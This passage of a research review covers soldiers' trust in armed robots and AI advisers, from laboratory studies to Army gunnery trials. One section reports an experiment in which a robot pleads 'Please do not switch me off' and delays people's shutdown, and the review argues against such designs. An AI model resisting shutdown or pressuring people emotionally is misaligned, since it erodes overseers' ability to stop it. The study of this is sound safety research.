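Other research also suggests that people respond strongly to what a machine does. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites a combined analysis of earlier studies in which trust had a correlation of 0.60 with a robot's reliability, 0.45 with transparency and 0.22 with a person's general tendency to trust (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, which tested a robot on security duty, trust varied with the robot's behaviour and with signs of threat in the surroundings.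 Telling people the basis for the robot's threat assessments made little difference to their trust.

All these studies rely on questionnaires, which soldiers cannot fill in during a fight. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, looked for signals that a system could measure continuously. They examined about 300 variables from soldiers in a combat vehicle simulator. Heart rate, breathing, pupil size, brain activity and some features of speech correlated with how much the soldiers said they trusted the machines.

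At the usual 5% significance level, about 15 of the 300 variables would appear significant by chance even if none were related to trust. The analysis of pupil size covered only seven soldiers over 16 missions. A soldier's heart can also race because the enemy is close, whether or not he trusts the robot. Crowell and colleagues called their analysis exploratory and planned experiments to deliberately raise and lower trust. Until such experiments succeed, a robot should not carry on with a task just because a soldier's pulse is calm.

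### Stated intentions

A machine's makers can begin to reassure people before it has done anything, by stating what they built it to protect. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, tested such statements on 340 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants judged an autonomous security robot whose description varied in whether its intent was benevolent or self-protective, and in how much authority it had to make its own decisions.

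This research is about machines that can hurt people. An earlier experiment, *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, showed 316 participants a two-minute video in which a security robot used a non-lethal device against one of three people.

Lyons and colleagues found that people trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent. This effect also depended on the robot's authority, and the results suggest that intent matters most when the robot can decide how to act on it. This is reasonable, because the robot's priorities make less difference to what happens if a person has to approve each use of force. For a squad, the equivalent statement might be that the robot never defends itself against its own side. That assurance would matter a great deal for a gun that selects its own targets but little for a remotely operated one.

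The participants had no way to check what they were told. By Kydd's reasoning, a statement so easy to make should have reassured them very little, but it did reassure them. A false statement would presumably have worked just as well, so the experiment shows that words can easily raise trust, but not that they improve its calibration. A squad would have better grounds for trust if the manufacturer also supplied records of tests in which soldiers ran up to the robot and pulled its stop switch.

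Participants also said they would rather see the robot used by the military than in public places. They were volunteers taking part at their computers, and few are likely ever to patrol with such a robot.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Designers can have a machine apologise after it makes a mistake. In 2021, Kox and Kerstholt compared an artificial agent that expressed regret, explained its error, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and recovered more when the agent also explained its error. But in another experiment, a robot fetched the wrong item and its apology made no significant difference.

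In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) tested 64 civilians and 65 military participants separately. Participants watched first-person videos of searches of two abandoned buildings, in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether it had detected danger. Halfway through each search the drone gave wrong advice, and for about half of the participants it then expressed regret and explained the error. In one of the buildings, it stated how certain it was each time it gave advice.

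Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. Among civilians, trust also fell less after wrong advice if the drone had expressed some doubt, and the apology helped trust to recover. Neither of these effects appeared in the military group. Soldiers may respond less to apologies and expressions of doubt, but with 65 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to military service. To show that soldiers respond differently, researchers would need to compare the size of the effect in the two groups directly, which requires many more participants.

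Stating certainty has an advantage over apologising, because soldiers can check it. If a drone gives many reports with 80% certainty, about one in five should be wrong, and a squad can test this by keeping count. In 2021, *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust* described a test with 326 people in which a robot that named its mistake and said how it would fix it seemed more capable than one that simply apologised. Yet people liked the apologising robot more, and only the apology made them more willing to use it. Apologies from an armed machine could therefore lead soldiers to rely on it too much.

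People tend to react badly when a robot denies responsibility for breaking their trust. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. They were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented the broken promise as a matter of integrity rather than competence and then denied responsibility. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared denial with apology and compensation. Denial made people the most uncomfortable, whether the robot had been incompetent or dishonest.

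Verbal attempts to regain trust also become less effective with repetition. *Agent-Based Simulation* cites a 2023 experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after a third violation. This is a good result for the squad, because a robot that has pointed its gun at friendly soldiers three times needs repair, and a fourth apology that worked would only keep it in service. The same paper cites later work in which a robot's empathic behaviour helped to restore trust over a series of tasks. Designers may therefore find ways to overcome people's growing resistance to such attempts, which would be welcome after a false alarm but dangerous if the robot really were faulty.

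### Errors and choices

A machine can also put someone in danger because it has prioritized something else. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students, nearly all Dutch, walk through a simulated forest and village behind a guide that was supposed to detect explosives. Half of the students followed a soldier and the other half followed a four-legged robot. An experimenter controlled both.

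During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. The guide then explained on one mission that its sensor had been too weak, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route "because we had to keep moving". Half of the students heard the explanations in the opposite order. The students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three grounds of trust in Mayer and colleagues' theory, three times on each mission on a scale from 1 to 5.

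| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Students' ratings of the guide's benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels when the guide had made an error. When the guide had made a choice instead, integrity ratings barely changed and benevolence ratings fell further, because the students had learned that the guide had been willing to risk their safety to save time. The pattern was the same for the human and robot guides. Earlier studies had suggested that people judge machines by results and humans by intentions, but both guides here were on-screen characters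 that could speak to the students but not listen to them, which may have made them seem alike.

Every group received an explanation, so part of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two explanations. The sample is a bigger problem, since 44 people is a small number for establishing a pattern that depends on the explanation, the quality rated and the time of rating. Kox and colleagues also point out that soldiers, who train to put the mission first, might forgive the choice more readily.

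The ratings of ability are the most worrying for a real squad. They rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after the guide admitted that its sensor was too weak, though nobody had repaired the sensor and it could miss the next explosive too. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor and not the guide that carried it, but a person walking behind a robot is in the same danger either way. The fall in ratings of benevolence after the guide's choice was better calibrated, because a robot with those priorities would take the same risk again until somebody reprogrammed it.

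In the Utrecht University thesis *Trust and moral trade-offs in human-robot teams (HRTs)*, Hennekens (2022) uses moral terms to describe what appears to be the same experiment. One explanation represented utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its overall results, and the other represented deontological reasoning, which judges it by duties. The later report's labels fit better because a weak sensor is not a moral reason. The two reports should count as one piece of evidence.

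Hennekens recommended caution about revealing that a robot makes utilitarian decisions, because knowing this damages trust. Such caution would preserve trust by keeping soldiers ignorant of something that could kill them. The 2025 paper suggests telling people the robot's priorities before the mission, which might also soften the shock. A squad leader could then decide whether to accept a robot that trades his men's safety for speed or to have someone change the setting.

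The students had orders to stay close to the guide, so their ratings don't show whether they would have stopped following it. People's ratings of a machine may not match their willingness to obey it. In another set of experiments, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people reversed simulated decisions to kill when a robot disagreed.

### Cadets and a four-legged robot

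Researchers at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, gave 357 cadets a robot to use in the woods during summer training, according to the academy's Modern War Institute. The robot was Spot, a four-legged model made by Boston Dynamics. Three in four of the cadets had never used a robot in training. They could give Spot spoken orders, such as to crouch behind a tree, and a researcher steered it so that it seemed to obey by itself. The researchers simulated autonomy so that differences in the robot's performance would not affect the results.

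Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. Most of these cadets did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end, and some never gave it an order. Those who used it sent it ahead to scout and clear rooms, and came to rely on it. Once, it walked through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. Other platoons had to push through thick woods to attack a vehicle. They were more enthusiastic at first, but abandoned the robot because they found it too loud, too slow and too hesitant on rough ground.

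The cadets who abandoned Spot in the woods were probably right, because it could not keep up with them. Their low trust was calibrated to that setting, but it would be harmful if they carried it into a town, since Spot did help in buildings. The platoons that ignored Spot in the raid were closer to disuse, and they learned nothing about the robot. However, the two missions differed in terrain, pace and purpose, and the cadets chose whether to use the robot. The published account also relies on quotations and gives no trust scores from before and after.

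Fifty-five cadets filled in questionnaires after working with the robot. Their trust in it correlated with how likeable they found it (0.50), how intelligent it seemed (0.36) and how safe they felt (0.32). Whether it seemed human or alive made no significant difference. The correlation with likeability does not show that a friendlier design would raise trust, because the cadets may simply have liked the robot for helping them. The correlation with safety is even weaker evidence about danger, because the operators kept the robot about two metres away from everyone.

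*The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), also based on exercises with Spot, reports that people who trusted the operator more also trusted the robot more, relied on it more and were more willing to use it again. The cadets therefore seem to have known that a person was involved, which makes the simulated autonomy less convincing. But the finding is still relevant to remotely operated guns, where trusting the robot mostly means trusting its operator.

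A robot's appearance may also influence people without their noticing. In a related experiment, 113 undergraduates pressed keys as fast as they could to sort pictures of Spot, pictures of a tracked reconnaissance robot, and pleasant and unpleasant words. They averaged 877 milliseconds when Spot shared a key with pleasant words and the tracked robot with unpleasant ones, and 939 milliseconds when the pairings were reversed. The difference suggests an implicit preference for Spot, perhaps because it looks like a dog.

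This preference did not correlate significantly with the attitudes the students reported, which may be because the questionnaires asked about robots in general while the sorting task compared two particular ones. The experiment also did not test whether a preference measured as a difference of 62 milliseconds affects behaviour. If it does, soldiers might be slower to suspect an armed four-legged robot than an equally dangerous tracked one.

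Training may correct some of these tendencies. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (May 2026) reported that cadets could learn to be more appropriately sceptical of a chatbot's answers. People have time to reconsider a wrong answer on a screen, but they may not have time when a gun is turning.

### What changes when the gun is real

The machines in these experiments could not shoot or otherwise harm the participants who judged them. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, most of the questionnaires measured only participants' opinions of the machines, which is weaker than trust.

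The stopping rule implies that experiments without danger will tend to overstate how long people keep working beside a suspect machine. If a player in a game loses 5 points for stopping a robot needlessly and 5 points if it hits him, he should let it continue until the chance of being hit passes 50%. With a real gun on a quiet road, where a needless stop still loses 5 points but a missed danger loses 100, the threshold is 4.8%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should therefore keep using the robot in the game and stop it on the road, though his estimate is the same in both places.

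Danger can also make soldiers rely on a robot more. The cadets valued Spot because it entered rooms in their place, and soldiers under real fire would have a stronger reason to send in a robot they doubted. Whether they rely on it too much or too little may depend on which they fear more, the enemy or the robot.

The failures were also unusually easy to understand. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues, 2024), two rovers stopped answering calls for three minutes, and the person working with them received a message about a possible communications problem. The squad in the village gets no such message when the turret turns, and has to decide whether the movement is an error, a choice or an attack before anyone can explain it. The experiments on apologies all begin after that point.

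The comparisons between groups are more likely to carry over to real danger than the trust scores themselves. Real danger is unlikely to make soldiers more forgiving of a robot that deliberately risked their lives than of one with a faulty sensor. But how far trust falls, and how many good days restore it, could be quite different with live ammunition. Trust scores have been collected during live gunnery, but range rules keep the barrel pointed away from the people giving them. Researchers could create a more realistic threat without live ammunition by fitting a robot with the kind of laser that soldiers use in training and letting its turret swing towards a squad without warning during an exercise. They could then record who moves, who reaches for the switch and who walks beside the robot the next day.

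## Laboratory experiments on overruling a machine or switching it off

Researchers have tested people's deference to a machine's judgment and their reluctance to act against the machine itself in separate experiments, mostly with students and online volunteers. A soldier who sees an armed robot turn its turret towards figures by a garden wall may leave the stop switch alone because the robot's screen labels them as enemies and he trusts the screen more than his own eyes. He may also hesitate because he has grown fond of the robot, or because it asks him not to press the switch.

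### Changing one's mind about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments with a simulated armed drone. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

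The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but it could not process images. It disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds, whatever the right answer was.

| Result | 135 students | 423 online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
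| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online volunteers did worse than chance. They were on average twice as old as the students, so the main result has held up in two quite different groups. However, the same team ran both experiments and recruited no soldiers for either.

Whether "overtrust" is a fair name for this depends on what the participants could have known. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they could judge it only by how often it disagreed with them. A person who is right 72% of the time should disagree with an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely from a robot that is guessing as from that adviser. The participants therefore had little evidence against the robot and none in its favour, yet most let it overrule what they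 had just seen. The online volunteers rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. A squad that has just received a new robot may be similarly inclined to trust it without evidence that it is reliable.

The robot had the most influence on people who were already unsure. People who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who gave way. People were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". This is mildly reassuring for cases where a robot wrongly labels friendly soldiers as hostile, provided that someone else in the squad has already recognised them.

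The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred as readily to a projected image as to a life-size humanoid in the room. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking box of cameras and 65.1% with the same box when it only displayed text. Making an armed robot look less human would therefore do little to stop soldiers from deferring to it.

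The paper suggests making people deliberate before they hear a machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. But participants in these experiments already had unlimited time to reach a first answer, and they committed to it before the robot spoke. Time to think may not help much once the evidence has disappeared from the screen.

### Advice that people can check

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to distinguishing features. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice that was right or wrong at random. They could often check the advice, and they could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI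 algorithm or a human analyst, described to participants either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If that is right, a one-hour briefing on a new robot could leave soldiers more reliant on it than no briefing. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in many ways and did not train anyone. They also counted every change of answer, so the fall to 16% could reflect healthy scepticism or a refusal to take good advice.

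These rates are far lower than those in the drone experiments, and much of the gap arises because Horowitz and Kahn included rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If the drone experiments are counted the same way, participants changed their identification in about 30% and 35% of all rounds, compared with 23% in the aircraft task.

Participants changed their answer less than two percentage points more often for the extensively tested algorithm than for the one still in testing, although evidence of testing should have made a large difference to how much they relied on the AI. The general public might therefore trust an armed robot with a long test record hardly more than a prototype.

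Future officers seem less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answers to follow a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9.0%. These percentages cover all such rounds, but the AI was wrong in only about half of them. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm.

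Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference but say that they cannot prove it. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did were much better at the task than the civilians, scoring 77% in practice against 52%. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less need to defer to anyone. This supports training soldiers in a squad to recognise their own side without the robot's help.

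Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected good advice, because the paper appears to count advice as followed only when someone changed their answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then received the same answer from the AI, would count as having rejected its advice. If cadets were right as often as they were during practice, such cases would account for about 200 of their 229 recorded rejections.

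Other recent research with military participants is consistent with the cadets' caution. According to Kahn and colleagues, Paul Lushenko's research, including a 2025 experiment in the US military, found that some groups trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. Such attitudes are weaker evidence than the aircraft task, where cadets had to act on the advice or ignore it.

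Even the cadets might resist bad advice less if they worked with a machine that was nearly always right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of overreliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A habit of not checking can form over years of working with a reliable weapon, as with the crews of Patriot missile batteries, but not over ten rounds with an adviser that is wrong half the time. The paper's three case studies of the problem include Army and Navy air defence.

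### Disagreeing with a tool or a teammate

Soldiers can compare a robot's warning with what they see around them. In a simulation of a security patrol, 118 psychology students played a soldier scouting a convoy's route with a robot. They stopped at 24 places, looked at each for about 20 seconds and then read the robot's verdict on whether the area was safe or threatening. The experimenters varied how dangerous each place looked by adding broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people. The robot gave half of the students physical reasons for its verdicts, such as traces of chemicals or a weapon-shaped X-ray image. It told the others that it inferred people's emotions and intentions from their breathing, speech or posture.

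The students trusted the robot most when its assessment matched how the street looked. This is reasonable up to a point, because where attacks are rare, a larger share of warnings will be false. But a warning is most useful when an ambush is well hidden and the street looks safe, so a soldier who trusts the robot only when it confirms his own impression gets little benefit from its sensors.

The students never learned whether the robot was right. They rated their confidence in it and their willingness to act on its advice, but did not have to turn the convoy back or drive on, so their ratings can't establish whether they would have overruled it. Disagreeing with a robot about a gun is also a much harder test than agreeing with it on a calm street.

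Students' general attitudes to robots predicted their trust better when the robot claimed to read people's intentions than when it measured chemicals. The experimenters took this as a sign that students judged the first robot as a teammate and the second as a tool. However, students saw only a small difference between the two. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how far the robot was making psychological judgments at 3.2 when it claimed to do so and at 2.8 when it gave only physical reasons.

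In *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) extend this distinction to disagreements. They argue that a person who sees a robot as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as a technical problem and compromise if he trusts the robot's performance. Someone who sees it as a humanlike teammate will explain the disagreement by what he thinks the robot believes or wants, and settling it will require trust in the relationship.

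For technical disagreements, Matthews and colleagues propose the Brunswik lens model, which compares the weights that two judges give to the same cues. Suppose a soldier and a robot both rate the threat from a man at 0.9 based on the long metal object he is carrying and 0.1 based on his relaxed posture. If the robot gives the object 70% of the weight, its overall threat score is 0.66. If the soldier gives posture 70%, his score is 0.34. They agree on the facts, and a display of both sets of weights would show why their scores differ. To study disagreements between teammates, the researchers suggest an immersive simulation in which a person and a robot can argue in natural conversation about what is happening.

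The theory still needs a direct test, but it suggests a danger when the turret turns. A soldier who regards the robot as a tool may look for the sensor or motor that caused the movement. One who regards it as a teammate may assume it has seen something he has not and wait for it to explain, which would be sensible beside an experienced human gunner but a mistake if a loose wire had moved the gun.

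### Protecting a robot with a life story

People may also be reluctant to act because they care what happens to the robot. Researchers including James Wen of the US Air Force Academy and Mark Billinghurst of the University of South Australia tested this with a game-like simulation called TEAMMATE. In the talk *Band of Brothers…and Bolts*, Wen said they used a background story to make participants feel empathy for a robot, then recorded over time the decisions that affected it. Earlier studies had usually measured empathy only once, at the end of a session.

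The University of South Australia (2019) announced that teams with a personified robot were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction than teams with an impersonal one. Participants who used their robot little or not at all achieved about as much overall by working harder. Participants with a personified robot were also willing to take more risks themselves. If soldiers behaved the same way in combat, they might enter a building themselves instead of sending in the robot meant to go first.

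Wen, Stewart and colleagues called their results preliminary in *Band of brothers and bolts* (2018). The university's announcement gives the 12% figure without the number of participants or a margin of error. The experiment measured willingness to sacrifice a robot, which is different from willingness to stop it. A soldier fond of his robot might press the stop switch sooner, for instance to keep it from driving onto a mine. His affection would be more dangerous if the switch failed and the squad had to shoot the robot to stop it from firing.

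### Switching off a robot that pleads

For *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering simple questions. Nao told jokes and talked about its likes and experiences with some participants, and kept to the task with others. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao responded to half of them with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

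Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Eight of these 14 people explained that they felt sorry for the robot, and six that they did not want to act against its will. Those who tried to switch it off took an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not.

| Earlier conversation | Average delay after an objection | Average delay without one |
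|---|---|---|
| Friendly and personal | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Limited to the task | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues found that people took longest, on average, to switch off a robot that had been businesslike and then suddenly expressed fear. They suggest that people needed time to reconcile this fear with their earlier impression of a machine. Delays in that group varied enormously, so a few very slow people may account for much of the average. The researchers had expected the friendly robot to be the hardest to switch off. People liked it more, and liking it was associated with more stress afterwards, but they did not take longer to switch it off.

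A military robot would probably talk like the impersonal version, so an unexpected objection from it might cause the same confusion. People who had more favourable attitudes to robots or were keen on technology waited longer when Nao objected, while people with very negative attitudes took about as long whether or not it did. So an army that selects enthusiasts to work with its robots may be choosing the soldiers whom an objection would delay most.

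At 600 rounds a minute, an extra 5.3 seconds would let a machine gun fire 53 more rounds. But the delay in this experiment is not a reliable guide to how long soldiers under fire would hesitate, because Nao was harmless and the participants had no reason to hurry. Leaving it on had no drawback for them, so under the rule for the stopping threshold they never had grounds to switch it off. The experiment showed that a plea can make people hesitate when they are free to choose, but it did not measure how much a plea would affect them when they could see a danger.

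The video recordings also showed that many people had trouble working the switch. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, only 36 managed it at the first attempt. Another 27 needed two or three attempts and eight needed four to seven, although an experimenter had shown everyone the button beforehand and told them to hold it down. Eleven people needed help. The delays in the table end at the first push, so they exclude the time spent on further attempts. On an armed robot, a switch that half its users could not work at the first attempt would be a serious fault, whatever they felt about the robot. Practice could correct this problem more easily than it could remove sympathy for the machine.

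### Reluctance, orders and design

Other experiments suggest that people will usually act against a robot when someone tells them to. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, analysed interviews with 65 people aged 18 to 83 who had spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. After the ten minutes, an experimenter handed them a metal mallet and told them to hit the robot hard on the head, explaining that people might one day have to disable a robot that had malfunctioned. All but three stood up to do it, and the experimenter then stopped them.

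Sixteen participants described some connection with the robot Pepper, and 37 said they had hit it against their wishes because they thought the blow was an essential part of the experiment. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a Lego robot as the victim. All 20 participants gave it the strongest electric shock even though they sympathised with it, compared with 65% in Milgram's original, where the victim was human. Horstmann's participants were free to choose whether to switch the robot off and had no reason to do so, which may be why sympathy had more effect on what they did. A standing order on when to stop the gun might therefore reduce hesitation as well as save time, because no soldier would have to decide for himself whether to stop a machine he likes.

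Riddoch and Cross also found that hesitation is a poor measure of affection for a robot. Twenty-five people worried about the cost of damaging Pepper, and 30 needed time to take in the strange request. Thirteen feared that the robot might react, perhaps by hitting back. A soldier approaching an armed robot would have much better reason to fear this, and the fear would slow him down even if he felt nothing for the machine. Being able to stop the robot by radio would help him more than making it less likeable.

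Designers still face a conflict, because soldiers may accept a robot more readily if it talks, explains itself and seems to have good intentions, but such features could also make it harder to stop. These experiments do not suggest that all of them do so equally. Human appearance had little effect on whether people followed a robot's advice to kill, and Nao's jokes did not make people slower to switch it off. In an earlier experiment, Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated three times as long to switch off an agreeable, intelligent robot as one that was neither, but intelligence could have caused the delay because both qualities were changed together. The evidence against letting a robot plead not to be switched off is stronger, although it comes from a single experiment with students.

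An armed robot's objection could contain information the squad needs, such as a warning that an enemy drone is approaching. A faulty robot could give the same warning, so the rule that a machine should stop before it answers still applies. If the drone is real, the squad loses the seconds it takes to arm the gun again.

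## Army trials with armed robots and surveys of soldiers

In the US Army's gunnery trials, soldiers and marines worked with robots that carried loaded guns, and sometimes a gun moved or fired when nobody wanted it to. The crews had more to fear than the people who hesitated to switch off the harmless robot Nao. They were in less danger than the squad in the village street, because they sat in a separate vehicle away from the muzzle. After they had dealt with real faults in the robots, researchers asked them what they thought of the machine.

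### The Wingman exercise

The Army's Wingman programme paired a crewed Humvee with a robotic one that carried a remotely operated gun. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes four days at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018, when one crew of soldiers and one of marines became the first military crews to operate the pair. In the crewed Humvee, a commander approved each target, a gunner aimed and fired the robot's gun, an operator drove the robot, and a fourth person searched for targets through a long-range sight. An engineer drove the crewed Humvee. The gun's automatic aiming was too inaccurate to use, so the gunners aimed by hand.

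The crews practised with an empty gun and with blanks, and each crew did two runs with live ammunition. An Army safety memo restricted live fire on the move, so the team put chocks under the robot's wheels whenever the gun was loaded. The chocks kept the robot from carrying a faulty gun towards anyone, but they also meant the trial could not show how crews would cope with a robot that could drive and shoot at the same time.

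Recordings of the crews showed at least one problem in 13 of their 14 runs. Many were minor, such as frozen video or a wrong range reading. But on the first day the gun jumped three times as a gunner switched it to fire, and over the next two days it misfired five times. Twice during the exercise, a gunner had no control of it. In one of the marines' live runs, the gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch.

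The gun's jumps when gunners switched to fire turned out to be part of the design. If a gunner disarmed the gun and then pressed the grip switch to move it, the mount entered a surveillance mode that raised the barrel but not the camera. Disarming the gun between targets was standard practice to prevent accidental shots, but the engineers had not expected it. The movement alarmed the gunners, who could not explain it. The engineers have since disabled the mode on the vehicle.

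These jumps give a rough estimate of how often a gun that is working as designed makes an alarming movement, which the stopping rule depends on. The earlier example assumed that such a movement is 100 times more likely during a malfunction. But if a working gun jumps in two runs out of 14, a jump can be at most seven times more likely during a malfunction. It would then raise a 0.1% chance of a dangerous fault to 0.7% at most, which is too low to justify a stop even on a quiet road. Fourteen runs are very few, and a barrel that jumps upwards is less worrying than one that swings towards friendly troops. Still, removing a harmless movement that looks alarming makes the remaining alarming movements better evidence of a fault.

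On the last day, the gun jumped three times while a soldier was pulling the trigger. In the same run it fired at too high an angle, and the crew had to cease fire. Schaefer and colleagues do not say whether the surveillance mode caused this too. A crew that had learned to ignore the jumps might have been slower to notice that something was wrong.

Some of the danger came from people. Before one live run, the marine operating the robot reversed it with the controls on a very sensitive setting and nearly hit the safety team's vehicle. Chocks cannot prevent such an accident, because the robot has to drive to its firing position before it can be chocked.

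In another live run, the soldiers had trouble regaining control of the gun after an emergency stop. Crews who expect a slow restart have a reason to wait longer before pressing the switch, because a needless stop would keep the gun out of action for longer. Trials usually measure how quickly a stop works, but recovery time also affects whether crews will use it.

Crew members said losing the radio link had damaged their trust in the robot, and some felt unsafe with the gun because it was unreliable. When the link failed, the display showed the failure but gave no instructions for responding to it. Crew members wanted to practise handling such faults before they met them on the range. Two also asked for more varied training, because rehearsing a single scenario can make a crew overconfident.

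Each run had seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points. On the last day, the soldiers scored 677 without live ammunition and 563 with it, and the marines scored 579 and 327. The faults probably explain some of the difference, but the scoring also changed, because in the runs without live ammunition the commander had to judge when a target would have been hit. Both crews came from units that train other troops, so less experienced crews might have found the robot harder to use.

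### Cadets in a simulator

Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, tested the Wingman software in a laboratory at West Point, where pairs of cadets acted as the robot's driver and gunner. A retired Army master gunner played their commander. After five minutes of instruction and a practice run, each pair did one exercise in which targets stayed up for 100 seconds and another in which they stayed up for the standard 50. The researchers recruited 48 cadets but got complete data from only 12 pairs because of technical problems, absences and lack of time.

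The cadets reached the qualifying score in 27 of 60 engagements in the first exercise and 31 of 60 in the second. Schaefer and colleagues consider this promising because ordinary crews train for six months before they try to qualify. The cadets did no worse with less time, but they always did the shorter exercise second, when they had more practice.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the cadets' average ratings of their readiness, confidence and trust mostly fell between 5.3 and 5.8. The exception was trust in the weapon's automation, which averaged 4.4 among gunners and 4.6 among drivers. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' trust had some specificity, because they rated the machine's functions differently and were more cautious about the lethal one, even though the gun was simulated.

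Pairs that hit their targets sooner in the second exercise tended to trust the weapon's automation more (the correlation between time to a hit and trust was −0.63). The automation may have helped them hit sooner and so raised their trust, or those who trusted it may have used it better. Schaefer and colleagues call the correlation significant but report a p-value of 0.060, above the usual limit of 0.05. A correlation of that size among 12 pairs should give a p-value of about 0.03, so one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, 12 pairs are too few to establish whether trust and speed are related.

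The researchers also took positive correlations between the cadets' answers to different questions as evidence that the teams were cohesive. But they calculated these correlations separately for gunners and drivers, so the results show that gunners who felt sure of themselves also tended to feel sure of the team, not that gunners and their drivers agreed. The correlations could be the same even if partners held opposite views of the robot.

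The cadets wore wrist sensors, and the researchers tested whether software could tell from the readings when someone was engaging a target. The best version was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used the gunner's wrist movement but not heart rate or sweat. Such software is not ready to judge whether a gunner trusts the gun, because it can barely detect when he is engaging a target.

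### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

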